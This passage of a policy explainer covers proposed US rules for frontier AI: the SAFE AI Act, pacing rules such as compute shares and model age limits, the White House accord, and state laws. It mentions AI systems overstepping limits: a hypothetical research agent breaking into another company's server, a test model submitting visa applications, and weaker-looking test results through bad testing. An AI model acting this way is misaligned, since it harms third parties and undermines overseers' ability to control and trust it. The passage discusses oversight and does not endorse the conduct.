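| When powers start | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Outside assessments have to wait until Commerce licenses assessors |

The draft SAFE AI Act covers internal use as well as release, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act has a similar structure but requires approval before release. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but see its 18-month delay as its biggest problem. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the bills, describes SAFE more modestly as a way to bring "an outside set of eyes" to the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release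 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

The provisions on growth go furthest. CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The oversight requirement would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because auditors can count chips and hours, while METR's capability tests are nearly saturated. A company could also make a model look weaker than it is by testing it badly.

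According to Lau and colleagues, the revision of FRONTIER added its requirements on automated research. Under these requirements, the government would learn that a company had automated its research, but nothing in them would stop the company. Even that would be a considerable gain, because people outside the companies know so little now.

### Rules for a slower pace

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes, in response, four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies. The paper was written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and describes its proposals as tentative.

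- A temporary halt to improving frontier models, including internal ones. Companies could be told to use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share.
- An age limit on the models used for AI research. A company might have to wait nine months after it finished training a model before using it for that purpose.
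- A ceiling on risk, for example less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

They would start with the halt as a stopgap, then choose either the compute shares or the age limit, and move to the risk ceiling once assessors were ready.

The compute shares in the example leave 5 per cent for everything else. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is 5,000 chips, and a training run that took 17 days on the whole site would take almost a year. For a company with one such site, the rule would be close to a pause. Customers would probably get cheaper access to existing models but wait longer for better ones, including any that could speed up medical research. Auditors would have to check that a company wasn't selling compute to a friendly firm that trained models for it. Publishing the safety research discourages companies from hiding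 capability work in the safety share, though it also gives useful results to rivals abroad.

The age limit slows the loop in which a model helps to build the next one. If nothing overlaps, then

full loops per year = 12 ÷ (months to build a successor + months of waiting)

| Waiting period | Full loops per year, if a successor takes four months |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3 |
| 3 months | 1.7 |
| 9 months | 0.9 |

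Amodei's November proposal includes a shorter version, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days. Progress would slow by less than the table suggests, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. But they would lose access to their best tools, perhaps for safety research too. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research when the same model fixes both the payment system and the training software.

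Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling ideal because companies could move faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. It is also the hardest option to apply. A 1 per cent monthly risk adds up to about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which is an alarming amount for a law to permit. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective estimates leave the rule open to government malice or incompetence.

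Another drawback is that the American lead over China could shrink, though the authors expect Chinese developers who copy American models to slow down too.

### The White House accord and the state laws

The accord that six company heads signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 relies on the companies to check themselves. On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the accord's promises, which CNA (2026) quotes.

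| Measure | What companies should do | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| White House accord | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |
| California law | Publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
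| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Undergo yearly independent audits | From 2028 |

The internal controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. A company that misses a date under the accord faces no legal penalty. The state laws are mandatory, but their fines are small for firms of this size. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the states' caps at $1 million to $3 million, while a House draft from June would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day.

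The Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new rules. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

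The task force has told companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is to build a system for reporting breaches and other problems. A company in a legal fight with an official's department may hesitate to report its failures to him, which is one reason to put incident reports under a law that defines what officials may do with them.

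### A model that takes over the research

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and keeps it for internal use. Within two weeks the model is planning and running most of the developer's experiments. Nothing goes wrong until 10 June, when one of the model's agents breaks into another company's server and staff notice the same day. The table assumes each tool is already in force.

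| Tool | What it would detect or prevent | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluator | The change in who does the research | By late March, with access to research records |
| Yearly audit | Any departure from the company's own framework | Up to a year later |
| Incident report | The break-in, if the legal definition covers it | By 25 June under a 15-day rule |
| Whistleblower | Anything an employee knows and considers wrong | Any day, or never |
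| Liability | Damage to the server's owner | Months or years after 10 June |
| Emergency order | Further use of the model | After someone has told officials |
| Wait of 60 or 90 days | Use of the model for AI research | Until 30 April or 30 May |
| Nine-month age limit | The same | Until 1 December |

Only the evaluator reliably finds out about the change before the accident. California's law would help a little, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally about every three months, but the company writes those assessments itself. An audit in September would be very late. If research had been running 1.9 times as fast as before, the company would have made over 11 months' worth of progress in those six months.

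The evaluator also needs to be able to report to someone with the power to act. Automated research isn't by itself an imminent catastrophe, so an emergency power that requires one might not apply, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover an unreleased model. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, CAISI could require more human oversight as soon as the evaluator reported the change. The age limit would prevent the problem at first, but only if an evaluator or auditor could check which models the company's researchers were using. A short wait would also only postpone the problem. Under a 60-day rule, the model could take over the research in May and still break into the server in June.

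### Self-policing, voters and the veto

Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP. The best argument for self-policing is that it can begin sooner than legislation. The accord's first deadline came three months after the signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect a year and a half after it became law. Companies also understand their own systems better than officials do, and they can change a test environment overnight.

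Critics answer that the companies have too much to lose by stopping. The Common Dreams article on public offerings reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Senator Elizabeth Warren told a hearing in December that Nvidia's conduct showed why technology executives couldn't be trusted to police themselves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

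INPO is probably the best precedent for self-policing, and its record supports the critics' case. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to step in when persuasion failed. INPO had pressed Peach Bottom for years, but the plant shut only when the NRC ordered it to. No such regulator backs the accord, although the threat of export controls may make companies more cooperative.

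The elections of November 2026 made binding rules more likely, but passing them would still take Republican votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. Up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would then have to join the Democrats.

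Polls show broad concern about AI, though the wording of the questions matters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish voters who fear rogue agents from those angry about electricity bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly, and four in five want to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development.

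The last figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey in which respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. They didn't have to weigh a specific drawback, such as a delayed medicine or China taking the lead in AI. The result is good evidence that voters would accept regulation, but it doesn't show support for a nine-month age limit or any other particular rule.

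Wiblin thinks narrower measures, including whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Congress could also attach AI rules to must-pass bills, which a president is more reluctant to veto.

States can act without Congress, though the administration has opposed them too. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia on safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary. Democrats won control of six more state governments in November. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline.
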